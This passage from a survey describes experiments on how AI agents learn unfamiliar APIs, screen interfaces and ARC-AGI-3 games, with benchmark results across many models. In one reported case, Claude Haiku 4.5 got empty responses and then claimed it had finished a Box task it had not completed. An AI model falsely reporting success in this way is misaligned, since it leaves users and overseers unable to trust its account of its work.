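
- The model that wrote the documentation invented inputs that did not exist or left out inputs that appeared in the demonstrations.
- It described optional inputs as required. This happened more often with more demonstrations, possibly because the same optional inputs appeared so many times.
- It told agents to include a time zone in dates, which caused an error when they did.
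- Larger sets of demonstrations did not fit into the amount of text that some models could process, and their success rate fell to zero.

A misleading error message caused the most damage. Order numbers in the shop had to begin with "#", and a call without it returned "Order not found" even when only the format was wrong. Patel and colleagues let agents practice on training tasks and had another model review their calls, but that model sometimes marked correct calls as errors. In two trials, the resulting guidelines included an instruction to remove the "#". When the researchers added a correct explanation by hand, the success rate rose from 10 to 49 percent.

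Practice helped more in the office, where an agent that began with model-written documentation improved from 30 to 39 percent when given guidelines based on its own attempts. The models were much weaker than current ones, so these results are now mainly of historical interest. But an error message as misleading as the one about "#" could also hold back a better learner.

Hallinan and colleagues' system, ToolObserver, does not need demonstrations by an agent with documentation. After each attempt, a second model, the editor, rewrites the tools' descriptions, and the agent tries again with the new ones. This repeats until the editor has nothing left to change or reaches a limit on rounds.

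ToolObserver was tested in the three environments of OpaqueToolsBench. The first consists of 150 simple requests, each with two to four unfamiliar functions. The editor has no access to the correct answer, so it has to learn from return values and error messages alone. In the hardest version, where the agent is given only meaningless function names, GPT-5 succeeded on 80 percent of requests with ToolObserver and 44 percent with Play2Prompt, an earlier method that tries out each tool separately on invented requests. GPT-5 needed an average of 3.4 rounds of rewriting.

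ToolObserver also used 3.5 to 7.5 times fewer tokens. Play2Prompt used about 1.7 million tokens on exploration in the hardest version, many of them on tools that turned out to be irrelevant. ToolObserver explores only the tools that come up while the agent works on the task.

In another version of the same test, the agent could read what each function did but not what inputs it took. At first it succeeded on none of the requests, because it kept calling functions without inputs. After the rewriting loop, GPT-5 succeeded on 86 percent, close to the 95 percent it reached with complete documentation.

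The other two environments were much harder, even though the editor could learn from training examples and see how well each attempt went. In one, the agent plays chess by choosing among four engines, each of which plays well in one phase of the game and makes random moves in the others. ToolObserver raised the share of turns in which GPT-5 chose the right engine from 24 to 40 percent. With accurate descriptions, GPT-5 chose the right engine in 64 percent of turns.

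In a second chess test, three engines differed only in strength. After the rewriting loop, GPT-5 chose the strongest one 29 percent of the time, below the 33 percent expected by chance. With accurate descriptions, it chose correctly every time. Hallinan and colleagues consider this measure too strict, since a weaker engine can still beat a weak opponent. The agent's estimated chess rating still rose from 1572 to 1756.

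But the editor's descriptions show that it had not understood the tools. It described the weakest engine as good at decisive attacks and the strongest as good at solid defense, without mentioning their difference in strength. In the test with four engines, it recommended the opening specialist for endgames, where that engine moves at random. So a tool description can be wrong even when it is based on experience and sounds precise.

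In the third environment, the agent answers difficult questions with several search engines, each covering a different subject. With ToolObserver, GPT-5 improved from 18.1 to 21.9 percent, close to the 22.5 percent it reached with accurate descriptions. When the agent also had an engine that covered all subjects, it improved only from 21.8 to 22.1 percent. Hallinan and colleagues tested only GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, so it is unclear how much better a current model would do.

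### Familiar services without documentation

Most agents work with software that has meaningful names and that models may have seen in training. In *Agent-Diff*, Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) measured how much documentation matters for such software. They built working copies of parts of four commercial services: Slack for messages, Box for files, Linear for project management and Google Calendar. Nine models had to complete 224 tasks by writing code that sent requests to these copies.

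Each model worked under three conditions. In the first, it received only the service's name and web address and had to find out by trial and error which requests the service accepted. In the second, it also received the documentation for that service, and in the third, the documentation for all four services. The researchers judged success by comparing the service's data before and after the attempt. An agent that changed anything unrelated scored zero for the task, which penalized careless probing in a way that ScrambleToolBench does not.

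Without documentation, the best model, DeepSeek-v3.2, passed 76 percent of its attempts, while the weakest passed 29 percent. Documentation for the relevant service raised the pass rate by an average of 7 percentage points. The gain was largest for Box, at 14 points, and close to zero for Slack. On a second measure, which gives partial credit and more weight to complex tasks, the average gain was only 2.4 points and could have been due to chance. Documentation for all four services was no more useful than documentation for the relevant one, and it lowered the average score on Linear.

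The small gains suggest that the models already knew much of what the documentation contained. The results for Box support this explanation. Box introduced hubs, a new way to organize files, in July 2025, after most of the models had finished training. Documentation improved the score by 19.0 points on the 13 tasks that involved hubs and by 3.4 points on the other 35 Box tasks.

Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the weaker models, had to place some research files in a hub. Without the documentation, it tried an older Box feature called collections, received empty responses and then reported that it had finished. With the documentation, it created the hub in its first step and completed the task.

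Without any documentation, the models still averaged 54 out of 100 on the hub tasks, compared with 73 on the other Box tasks. The new features were harder to use, but far from impossible. The request names were still meaningful, and a model that knows how Box handles folders can guess well how it handles hubs. Thirteen tasks are too few for a precise estimate, and the hub tasks may differ from the others in ways unrelated to their novelty.

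Pysklo and colleagues also looked at how agents recovered from errors. The better models tended to check whether the conditions for a request were met and to break the problem into smaller steps, while the weaker ones more often repeated the same request. An agent could often recover from an error during a request, but no attempt succeeded if the agent had chosen the wrong type of request.

Meaningful names can matter even when a description is available. *Live API-Bench* (2025) replaced function names with numbered labels and left the other information in place. Performance fell on all of its datasets, slightly on one and severely on two others.

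### Newer models and a misleading manual

*ExplorationBench* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a more recent experiment, tested stronger models on a small invented programming language with 31 rules to discover. The models were given a manual that was partly wrong. Many of the language's commands look familiar but behave unexpectedly. For example, the language silently changes every number in a program, so a command to print 100 prints 127. The manual also says that the command for picking an item from a list counts from zero, but it counts from one.

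Ten systems, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, could run up to 48 test programs over four rounds. They then had to solve 70 new tasks without running anything. Each system made three independent attempts at the whole process. Before exploring, no system solved more than 16 percent of the tasks in any attempt. Afterward, Claude Opus 5 solved 89 percent in its best attempt and GPT-5.6 Sol 88 percent. Systems that had the same number of turns to think but could not run programs solved at most 11 percent.

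Learning could be very fast. In its best attempt, GPT-5.6 Sol could correctly state 8 of the 31 rules before exploring and 28 after the first round, and its score rose from 11 to 82 percent over that round. It learned this quickly partly by testing several things in one program. It learned two rules about counting positions in a list from a single probe, and 51 of the 70 tasks depended on at least one of them.

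The choice of probes was important. When the researchers gave every system the same sequence of programs, generated at random from templates, the median score was 6 percent. When they instead replayed each system's own best sequence and showed it the results, without letting it choose what to try, the median was 41 percent. It was 67 percent when the systems chose for themselves, but that figure uses each system's best attempt out of three, which favors free choice. Using each system's average score instead, the median with free choice was about 43 percent, so choosing each probe may help little more than seeing the results of good ones.

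Even when a system correctly stated every rule that a task required, it solved the task only 73 percent of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 70 percent when it received a complete list of the rules without exploring, which was lower than its score after discovering the rules itself, so exploration seems to have given it practice as well as information.

The results differed in a second test, where the systems had to discover 24 altered rules of logic by submitting proofs. The best attempt reached 81 percent, while systems given the rules scored between 96 and 100 percent. The ranking also changed considerably. Gemini 3.8 Flash tied for third place in the programming test but came last in logic, so skill at learning one kind of interface is a poor predictor of skill at learning another.

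Results also varied greatly between attempts by the same system. In the programming test, Kimi K3 scored 79 percent in its best attempt and 6 percent in its worst. Claude Opus 5 ranged from 49 to 89 percent, and GPT-5.6 Sol from 74 to 88 percent. Most of the variation came from which programs the agent happened to try and what it concluded from them. Zhang and colleagues rule out inconsistent answering as the main cause, because scores differed by only a few points when an agent answered the same questions again after a given attempt. They also rule out unused calls, because every attempt used at least 45 of the 48 available.

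## Experiments with unfamiliar graphical interfaces

A graphical interface usually gives an agent less explicit feedback than a command line. A command with the wrong inputs may return a message that lists the right ones, but a drag that misses its target only changes the picture, so the agent has to compare the screen before and after to work out what went wrong.

### How an agent operates a screen

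The harness sends the model a screenshot, and the model replies with an action and a position, such as a left click 512 pixels from the left edge and 742 from the top. The harness performs the click and returns a new screenshot. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* lists 17 actions that its models can request, including clicking, typing, scrolling and zooming in on part of the screen.

A model can also request several actions at once, such as clicking a search box, typing a few words and taking a screenshot. This saves time, but the model doesn't see the screen until the last step. OpenAI recommends that its model GPT-6 Astra write short programs to control the mouse and keyboard, and check the screen after each small group of actions. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action has worked without checking, and suggests telling it to take a screenshot after every step.

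An agent can drag an object with a single action that presses the mouse button at one point, moves the pointer to another and releases the button. It can also press, move and release in separate steps, looking at the screen after each one.

Separate steps and a bundled drag both work on a familiar interface. But suppose an agent has to turn an object with a slider, as in the earlier example, and doesn't know how far each pixel turns it. With separate steps, it can press, move a short way, see the result, move the remaining distance and release. A bundled drag requires it to choose the whole distance before it sees any movement. If the interface treats the first release as the final answer, the agent can't use what it learns from the drag to correct that answer.

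Lu, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Learn from Move* by training versions of the same small model on six screen tasks. The version with separate steps succeeded in 50.0 percent of test episodes, and the version with bundled clicks and drags in 19.6 percent. On an ordinary drag task, bundling did no harm: the success rate was 96 percent with separate steps and 100 percent with bundled ones. But on a task that required moving the pointer over icons to read their hidden labels, bundling lowered the rate from 99.3 to 2.0 percent.

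### Three levels of evidence

These six tasks make up LatentGUIWorld, a benchmark that Lu and colleagues published in October 2026. It sorts tasks by the evidence an agent needs before it can choose the right action:

- At level I0, the agent can work out what to do from the screen and its general knowledge.
- At level I1, the agent has to reveal something first, but the result of the probe directly shows the answer.
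- At level I2, the agent has to infer hidden dynamics by comparing its action with the change it caused.

The tasks form three pairs, with 150 test episodes per task. In the first pair, the agent drags a colored shape into the matching outline. The ordinary version (I0) has a fixed view, and the shape follows the pointer exactly. In the other version (I2), the pointer stays at the center of the screen and the view moves instead, as in a first-person video game. The shape also moves by a different distance from the mouse:

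distance the shape moves = *g* × distance the mouse moves

The sensitivity *g* stays the same within an episode but varies between episodes, falling either between 0.5 and 0.8 or between 1.2 and 1.5. As with the slider, one probe is enough to find *g*. For example, if the mouse moves 100 pixels and the shape moves 60, *g* is 0.6.

In the second pair, ten identical icons hide different messages, and the agent has to click the one with a particular message. With a fixed view (I1), it can read a message by moving the pointer onto the icon. With a moving view (I2), it also has to learn how far the view shifts.

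In the third pair, the agent rotates part of an image until it lines up with the rest, by moving the mouse horizontally in one version and around an outer ring in the other. Both are I2 tasks because the sensitivity and the direction of the rotation vary between episodes.

The instructions are the same for both tasks in a pair, so they do not reveal that the controls work differently. In most pairs, the first screenshot is also the same. An agent can discover the difference only by acting.

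### Results on hidden dynamics

The table shows the percentage of episodes in which each agent succeeded. The last column is the average over the four I2 tasks.

| Agent | Drag, fixed view | Drag, moving view | Icons, fixed view | Icons, moving view | Rotation, horizontal | Rotation, outer ring | I2 average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100 | 2.0 | 100 | 56.0 | 65.3 | 56.7 | 45.0 |
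| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 0.0 | 100 | 1.3 | 32.7 | 16.7 | 12.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 100 | 6.0 | 100 | 3.3 | 25.3 | 6.0 | 10.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 4.7 | 100 | 0.7 | 18.0 | 5.3 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 80.0 | 0.0 | 19.3 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Qwen-CUA | 99.3 | 0.7 | 92.7 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Five other agents specialized in screens | 7.3–59.3 | 0.0–0.7 | 8.0–14.7 | 0.0–1.3 | 0.0–3.3 | 0.0–3.3 | 0.3–1.8 |

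The four strongest general-purpose models had perfect scores on both fixed-view tasks, but none succeeded in more than 6 percent of episodes on the drag task with a moving view. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in only 3 of the 150 episodes, although OpenAI had promoted the model's ability to use a computer when launching it in September 2026 (Forlini, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, 2026).

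An agent that assumes the shape follows the mouse exactly will always fail on this task, because the shape stops 20 to 50 percent short of the target or goes 20 to 50 percent too far. The agent could correct this without calculating the sensitivity, by checking the remaining distance after each move and moving the mouse by that amount. Each move would at least halve the error, so a shape 300 pixels from its target would be within 10 pixels after five moves at most.

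Rotation requires more inference, because an agent that gets the direction wrong will move further from the target with each correction. Astra still succeeded in most rotation episodes, so its failure on the drag task probably doesn't come from a general inability to infer hidden rules. A more plausible explanation is that the drag task looks familiar, so the agent acts on its prior knowledge of how dragging works.

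The recorded attempts are consistent with this. Lu and colleagues found that agents on the drag task sometimes moved and immediately pressed the button, without checking how the view had shifted. On the rotation tasks, the four strongest models sometimes held the button down, watched the image turn and adjusted their next movement. But their corrections were unreliable, and Astra sometimes lined up the image but kept moving before releasing the button.

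The scores also depend on the harness. Each agent could give at most 12 responses per episode, but a response from Astra could contain a program with many actions, while one from Kimi K3 contained a single action. In the icon task with a moving view, an agent limited to one action per response might need all 12: two moves to reach the first icon and learn the sensitivity, nine more to check the other icons, and one click. A single mistake could then make it fail the episode. The results therefore do not show how many actions each model needs. Without a human baseline, it is also unclear how people would do with the same limit.

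### Missing ability or missing habit

An agent may fail to learn an interface because it cannot interpret the feedback or because it does not look for any. In the earlier test with long-division problems, much of the failure came from not looking, since models tried far more tools once they knew that one of them would help.

Lu and colleagues tested this by adding two sentences to GPT-6 Astra's instructions and changing nothing else. The first was "Before attempting to solve the task, first explore the environment." The second said that the environment was egocentric, meaning that the view moves with the agent. They used the first 50 episodes of each moving-view task.

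| Task | Successes without the sentences | Successes with the sentences |
|---|---:|---:|
| Icons, moving view | 28 of 50 | 41 of 50 |
| Drag, moving view | 1 of 50 | 11 of 50 |

Both gains are too large to be likely by chance. Astra did better with the same tools and the same number of responses, so at least part of its failure came from how it approached the tasks. But only the first sentence encourages a habit, while the second reveals part of what Astra was supposed to discover, and nobody tested the two separately.

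Astra still failed 39 of the 50 drag episodes with this help. It may not have explored enough despite the instruction, or it may have been unable to use what it saw. *GUI Knowledge Bench* (2025), a set of questions about 292 applications, provides some support for the second explanation. It found that models could usually identify what a button or menu was for, but had difficulty recognizing the state of a system, predicting actions and judging whether a task was complete. However, the models it tested are more than a year old.

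Tests on phone apps provide separate evidence that agents lack the habit of exploring. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Chart the Invisible*, gave seven agents a screenshot and a description of something to find. When the target was visible, the agents chose the correct click 90.1 percent of the time. When they had to swipe to reveal or reach it, they chose the correct swipe only 42.9 percent of the time. In 84 percent of the failures, they clicked on the wrong visible item instead of exploring.

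The agents did better with vertical swipes (57.4 percent) than with horizontal ones (25.3 percent). Lists on phones usually scroll vertically, so the agents seem to explore mainly where they expect to find something.

Hu and colleagues then trained a model to mark the parts of a screen that scroll. These marks and a written hint about swiping raised the average completion rate on tasks that required exploration from 64.8 to 82.7 percent. The share of correct swipes in single decisions rose less, from 46.0 to 53.9 percent. As in the experiment with Astra, the help combined a reminder to explore with information about the interface.

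### Training a small model to explore

Lu and colleagues also trained a model with 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, to do the six tasks. The model, called LatentLearner-9B, first learned from 4,000 successful demonstrations of each task, in which a script moved the mouse step by step and reacted to the results. Three copies of this version then practiced one pair of tasks each, with rewards for success. The table gives the success rates in percent.

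| Task | Before training | After demonstrations | After practice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Drag, fixed view | 0.7 | 96.0 | 96.7 |
| Drag, moving view | 0.0 | 41.3 | 92.0 |
| Icons, fixed view | 0.0 | 99.3 | 100 |
| Icons, moving view | 0.0 | 40.7 | 75.3 |
| Rotation, horizontal | 0.0 | 11.3 | 27.3 |
| Rotation, outer ring | 0.0 | 11.3 | 11.3 |

On the drag task with a moving view, the trained model succeeded in 92.0 percent of episodes and GPT-6 Astra in 2.0 percent. The task is therefore possible within 12 responses and does not require a large model.

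The trained model also adjusted its movements to the sensitivity. An agent that ignored the sensitivity would move the mouse by exactly the remaining distance. After the demonstrations, the model typically moved the mouse 23 percent farther than the remaining distance when the response was weak and 24 percent less when it was strong. The ideal adjustments were about 53 percent farther and 27 percent less. After practice, the model's movements matched the ideal more closely, and their correlation with the ideal movements rose from 0.61 to 0.80.

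But these figures include only episodes in which the model moved the shape. It failed to move the shape in 70 of the 150 episodes before practice and in 5 afterward. When it did move the shape, its success rate rose from 78 to 95 percent. Most of the improvement therefore came from getting hold of the shape, which also requires noticing how the view moves.

This high score does not mean that the model could learn any new interface within 12 actions, because it had already learned the kind of rule in training and only had to find the right number. Each copy had made about 25,600 practice attempts, on top of the demonstrations, and the test drew sensitivities from the same ranges as training. The test did use new messages and, in half of the drag episodes, new shapes. The rotation results also show that the same training can fail on another kind of control.

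Some evidence suggests that exploration can emerge without direct examples. Lu and colleagues trained another version on demonstrations that always went straight to the right icon and clicked. In the fixed-view icon task, this version still checked several icons in 46 of its 61 successful episodes. When the first message was wrong, it moved on to other icons, although none of its demonstrations for that task included a wrong guess.

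### Discovering what an interface offers

*Toward Autonomous UI Exploration* (Nica, Shanbhogue and colleagues, 2025) introduces *UIExplore-Bench*, an early attempt to measure exploration by itself, without the known goals of the tasks above. The benchmark counts how many different functions an agent finds in 2,000 actions on a copy of GitLab, a website where programmers store and manage code. Links to different projects count as one function, so an agent can't raise its score by opening many similar pages.

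Three people with different levels of experience each explored the site for an hour, and their average counts as 100 percent. The agents explored three versions of the site: one full of projects, one without projects, and a fresh installation where the agent was not logged in. Some agents could read the page's underlying structure, while others could see only the screen.

| Agent | Full site | No projects | Fresh installation | Average |
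|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **With page structure** | | | | |
| Follows links as deep as possible | 15.7% | 21.3% | 2.4% | 13.2% |
| Random actions | 44.1% | 17.4% | 3.7% | 21.7% |
| Opens nearby links first | 89.5% | 30.5% | 5.8% | 41.9% |
| UIExplore-AlGo | 80.4% | 74.9% | 76.4% | 77.2% |
| **With the screen** | | | | |
| Random actions | 37.6% | 9.0% | 3.1% | 16.6% |
| Random clicks on known buttons and links | 67.6% | 23.3% | 5.2% | 32.1% |
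| GUI-Bee | 69.9% | 25.8% | 5.3% | 33.7% |
| UIExplore-AlGo | 59.3% | 60.1% | 57.6% | 59.0% |

UIExplore-AlGo is the researchers' own agent and the only one in the table that uses language models. GPT-4o suggests larger steps, such as creating a project, and prioritizes those likely to reveal new parts of the site. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then carries out the clicks. GUI-Bee, an earlier method, learns which actions tend to reveal new pages. In this test, GUI-Bee and the agent that clicked known buttons and links at random received the exact positions of everything clickable, while UIExplore-AlGo had to find clickable items in the screenshot.

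On the full site, simple methods found more functions than the language models did. In the fresh installation, the simple methods found almost nothing, because most functions appear only after someone has created an account and a project. Random clicks rarely complete those steps, whereas language models have learned in training that websites have sign-up forms and what to enter in them.

Given only the screen, UIExplore-AlGo scored an average of 21.0 percent after 500 actions, 37.3 percent after 1,000 and 59.0 percent after 2,000. The score was still rising steadily when the test ended, so it would probably have been higher in a longer test. Most results come from a single run, and repeated runs can differ considerably. In one of three runs on the site without projects, the agent failed to create a project and did no better than the simple methods.

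The main score counts a function as soon as it appears, even if the agent never uses it or learns what it does. Nica and colleagues therefore also counted the functions that agents tried. With access to the page structure, UIExplore-AlGo tried an average of about 600 different functions in its 2,000 actions, while the agent that opened nearby links first tried about 170. The scores are a poor guide to how fast a current agent would explore an unfamiliar program, because both models in UIExplore-AlGo are now old and the benchmark covers only one website, which models may know from their training.

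### Learning from tutorials and from exploration

Fu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TutorialGUI*, compared what agents gain from tutorials with what they gain from trying the software. They used 169 tasks in six scientific programs, including GRASS GIS for maps, ChimeraX for molecules and KAlgebra for mathematics. Their system builds a library for each program before an agent attempts the tasks:

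1. A model reads the official tutorials and extracts procedures, such as how to plot a function. It also writes "knowledge cards" that explain concepts and features.
2. It carries out each procedure in the real program, fills in missing steps and keeps the procedure only if it works.
3. It explores from the procedures that work. After learning to give a molecule a solid surface in ChimeraX, for example, it might try making the surface transparent or choosing a dotted one. It tests every new procedure before adding it to the library.

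The table shows how often GPT-5.5 completed the tasks with different parts of the library.

| Help available to GPT-5.5 | All six programs | GRASS GIS | KAlgebra |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 19.9% | 12.8% | 12.9% |
| Cards only | 32.4% | 31.4% | 48.4% |
| Cards and untested tutorial procedures | 25.9% | 6.9% | 57.0% |
| Cards and tested tutorial procedures | 29.9% | 8.8% | 59.1% |
| Cards, tested tutorial procedures and procedures found by exploration | 48.2% | 49.0% | 80.7% |

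Exploration increased the number of working procedures from 467 to 997 and raised the success rate from 29.9 to 48.2 percent. The gain came gradually over six rounds. A seventh round added 40 procedures but did not improve the results.

GPT-5.5 did better with the cards alone than with the cards and the tutorial procedures, even after testing. The difference was largest in GRASS GIS. This is possibly because tutorials cover only selected uses of a program, so the agent may have followed a procedure that worked but did not fit its task. The full library added about 16 points compared with the cards alone.

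However, nobody tested exploration without tutorials. The system started from tutorial procedures and could consult the tutorials and manuals while it explored, so the experiment shows that exploration can extend documentation but not that it can replace it. The full library also helped little with proofs in Lean, raising the success rate from 3.9 percent to 7.7 percent, possibly because using the interface is a small part of the difficulty.

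One model can pass on what it learns to others. Qwen3.8-Max built the library, which helped GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.5 without retraining. Kimi's success rate rose from 9.2 to 24.3 percent. An agent may therefore need to explore a new program far less if another agent has already explored it.

### Screens that change between observations

Most screen agents see only one image after each action, so they can miss anything that appears and disappears between images. *Benchmarking and Improving GUI Agents in High-Dynamic Environments* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) introduces DynamicGUIBench, which tests this with 149 tasks in ordinary desktop software. In some tasks, a warning interrupts the work or a list changes order. In others, the agent needs information from an earlier step or has to react to something in a video.

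In one example, a login page briefly displays a message to click "Refresh". An agent that misses the message sees only a login page that does not work and keeps clicking the login button. More attempts help little if none captures the message. Qwen3-VL-8B, the best existing agent in the test, completed 14.8 percent of tasks with a limit of 15 steps and 15.1 percent with a limit of 50.

Liu, Pan and colleagues built an agent that records the screen as a video and picks out the most relevant images. It completed 22.1 percent of tasks, compared with 15.1 percent for Qwen3-VL-8B without the images. Adding the images accounted for only a small part of this gain, raising the score to 17.4 percent, or by about three tasks. Most of the remaining gain came from a second model, GPT-5.4-mini, which reviewed the agent's progress. When Qwen3-VL-8B did the reviewing instead, the score fell to 11.3 percent.

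The agents in this comparison were OpenAI's o3, from 2025, and mostly small open-weight models, so the low scores are weak evidence about the strongest current agents. Some of the agents also struggled with ordinary desktop tasks. Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, completed only 25.8 percent of tasks in OSWorld, an older benchmark without such hidden changes, so much of its difficulty probably did not come from missed events.

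## Experiments in games with no stated rules

In the tests with unfamiliar screens, the agents knew what they had to achieve but not how the controls worked. In ARC-AGI-3, they are not told the goal either. The ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, released this set of 135 small video games in March 2026. The agent gets no instructions, so it has to play to find out what each control does, what the rules are and how to win.

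### How the games work

According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), every game uses a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colors. Each game has its own selection of actions from five keys, an undo command and a click on any cell. The grid changes only when the agent acts, so the agent can think for any length of time between moves.

The designers kept words, numbers, recognizable pictures and conventions such as green for "go" out of the games, so a player can rely only on basic ideas about the world, for example that objects persist, collide and fall.

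Suppose the grid shows a blue square, some gray lines and a red ring. The agent presses a key, and the square moves up. It presses the same key again, and the square stops at a gray line, so gray lines are probably walls. Moving the square into the ring might complete the level, but the agent can find out only by trying. On the next level, the ring might do nothing until the square has touched something else.

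Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and the later ones combine rules from earlier levels, so an agent that passes one level by luck will probably get stuck soon afterward. By the foundation's standard, random play should complete a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, although the foundation allows a higher rate at the start. In one public game, random play completes the first level once in 355 attempts.

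Only 25 of the games are public. The foundation uses 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models and keeps another 55 for its annual competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly work in different ways, so knowing the public games should be of limited help.

### The human baseline

The foundation recruited 486 members of the public to try 414 candidate games at a test center in San Francisco. They received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes.

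Ten people tried each game. The foundation accepted a game only if at least two of them completed every level the first time they saw it, and otherwise sent it back to its designer. The foundation's statement that humans can solve all of the games means that some people can solve each game, not that a typical person can solve them all. OpenAI estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester scored 48 percent on the public games (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

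The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so it excludes anyone who gave up. With an even number of people, the foundation uses the higher of the two middle values. On the hardest levels, the baseline can depend on very few people. If only two completed a level, the baseline is the number of actions taken by whoever needed more.

### How the score works

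The score for a completed level is

(*h* / *a*)²

where *h* is the human baseline and *a* is the number of actions the agent took. Suppose the baseline is 10 actions. An agent that also takes 10 scores 100 percent, one that takes 20 scores 25 percent, and one that takes 100 scores (10/100)² = 1 percent. Without the square, the agent with 20 actions would score 50 percent, which the foundation considers too high for such an inefficient performance.

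In an official test, the agent in this example would never reach 100 actions, because the foundation saves money by stopping an agent after five times the baseline, which is 50 actions here. The limit has little effect on the scores, because a level completed in 50 actions earns only 4 percent. But an agent that scores zero might have learned the game with more actions.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights rise from 1 for the first level to 5 for the fifth, for a total of 15. An agent that completes the first three levels as efficiently as people and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 15 = 40 percent. An agent that completes all five with twice as many actions as people scores 25 percent, although it has learned the whole game.

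The foundation has changed the scoring since launch. An agent originally earned nothing extra for beating the baseline, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Under the April 20 rules, an agent can earn some extra credit on one level to offset slower performance on another.

The choice of baseline has a much larger effect. The foundation prefers the median because one exceptional player cannot distort it. Suppose the median player needs 30 actions for a level and the fastest needs 15. An agent that takes 30 scores 100 percent against the median but would score 25 percent against the fastest.

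### Scores during 2026

At the launch in March, none of the leading models reached 1 percent on the semi-private games. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5 percent, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4 percent and GPT-5.4 0.2 percent.

A much simpler program, StochasticGoose by the company Tufa Labs, had done better in a trial competition in the summer of 2025, although on only three hidden games. It used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the picture, and it scored 12.58 percent and completed 18 levels. The foundation calls this approach an informed search that tries as many actions as possible in the hope of finding a winning combination by chance. The early language models may have understood more about games in general, but they did not use that knowledge to explore successfully.

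The table shows how the best scores rose during 2026. The foundation tests models in two harnesses. In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The other, called the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and summarizes long conversations. The latest scores in the standard harness come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), which reports the foundation's December 4 results. The other figures come from ARC Prize's *Results* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

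| Date | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September 2 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October 13 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

After GPT-6 Astra's release, many reports compared its 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored in July. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores come from different harnesses, and that TNW's own launch coverage had made the same mistaken comparison. In the standard harness, scores rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, which is still a very large gain for eight weeks.

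The standard test has also changed slightly. By the time ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 1.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, the foundation had rewritten the prompt to invite models more clearly to carry notes forward. This makes the March scores harder to compare with later ones, but it can't explain much of the rise, since Opus 4.8 still scored so low.

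Some recent models do poorly. In September and October, Grok 4.7 scored 10.1 percent, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.8 percent and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8 percent. Most of the models that score above 90 percent are the most capable ones that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic offer.

A weaker model can still do well in a harness built for these games. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry based on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model that anyone can download. The entry ran for nine hours on one graphics card without internet access and scored 75.56 percent on the competition's public leaderboard. Its agents tried a few actions at a time to test their ideas about the rules. They saved confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts in files, which remained available when the model's working memory filled up.

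Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56 percent, according to Faisal. This score is not directly comparable with those in the table, because the competition uses different games and limits the hardware. Frieder attributes the result to a combination of many design and training choices. Nobody trained the model on the test games, although one of the submissions switched after six hours to a version with additional training.

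### How the strongest agents learn a game

In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined why models were still failing. ARC Prize staff wrote a strategy for each public game and used coding agents to compare it with the models' recorded reasoning. The models often correctly noticed what a single action did but drew the wrong conclusion about how the game worked.

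GPT-6 Astra was much better at combining such observations. It kept notes on objects, positions, rules and unfinished plans, using a compact notation it had invented. For one game, it listed the grid positions of the control that rotated an object and the controls that made other parts longer or shorter. It could then write a plan as a series of changes, such as extending one part to length 3 and retracting another to length 2.

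The foundation also tested Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where it could write and run programs. In one game, a maze with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find a path. When it met guards, it wrote another program with rules for combat, and later a third for guards that moved. A fourth program compared Astra's predictions with what happened in the game.

Like Angluin's algorithm, the agent corrects its model after a wrong prediction, but it must find the counterexamples itself by playing. Once the model is good, the agent can search for a solution inside its own program, where mistakes do not count as actions.

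With the Provider Adapter and the highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0 percent of levels, according to the official action counts. It used 51.7 percent fewer actions per level on average, which would mean about 24 actions on a level where the median successful player needs 50. The counts include the actions Astra took to discover the rules as well as those it took once it knew them.

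The foundation found that results were close to all or nothing. Once a leading model understood how a game worked, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. The foundation had expected AI agents to keep needing more exploration than people even after they could complete the games.

A total action count combines the actions an agent spends learning the rules with those it spends playing. To separate the two for people, the foundation compares the fewest actions any tester needed on a first attempt with an estimate of the fewest possible for someone who already knows the rules. If these are 30 and 18, for example, the tester spent about 12 actions learning how the level worked. The same subtraction would give only a rough measure of an agent's exploration, because an agent can understand the rules and still choose a poor route, and an action taken to test the rules can also move it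 closer to the goal.

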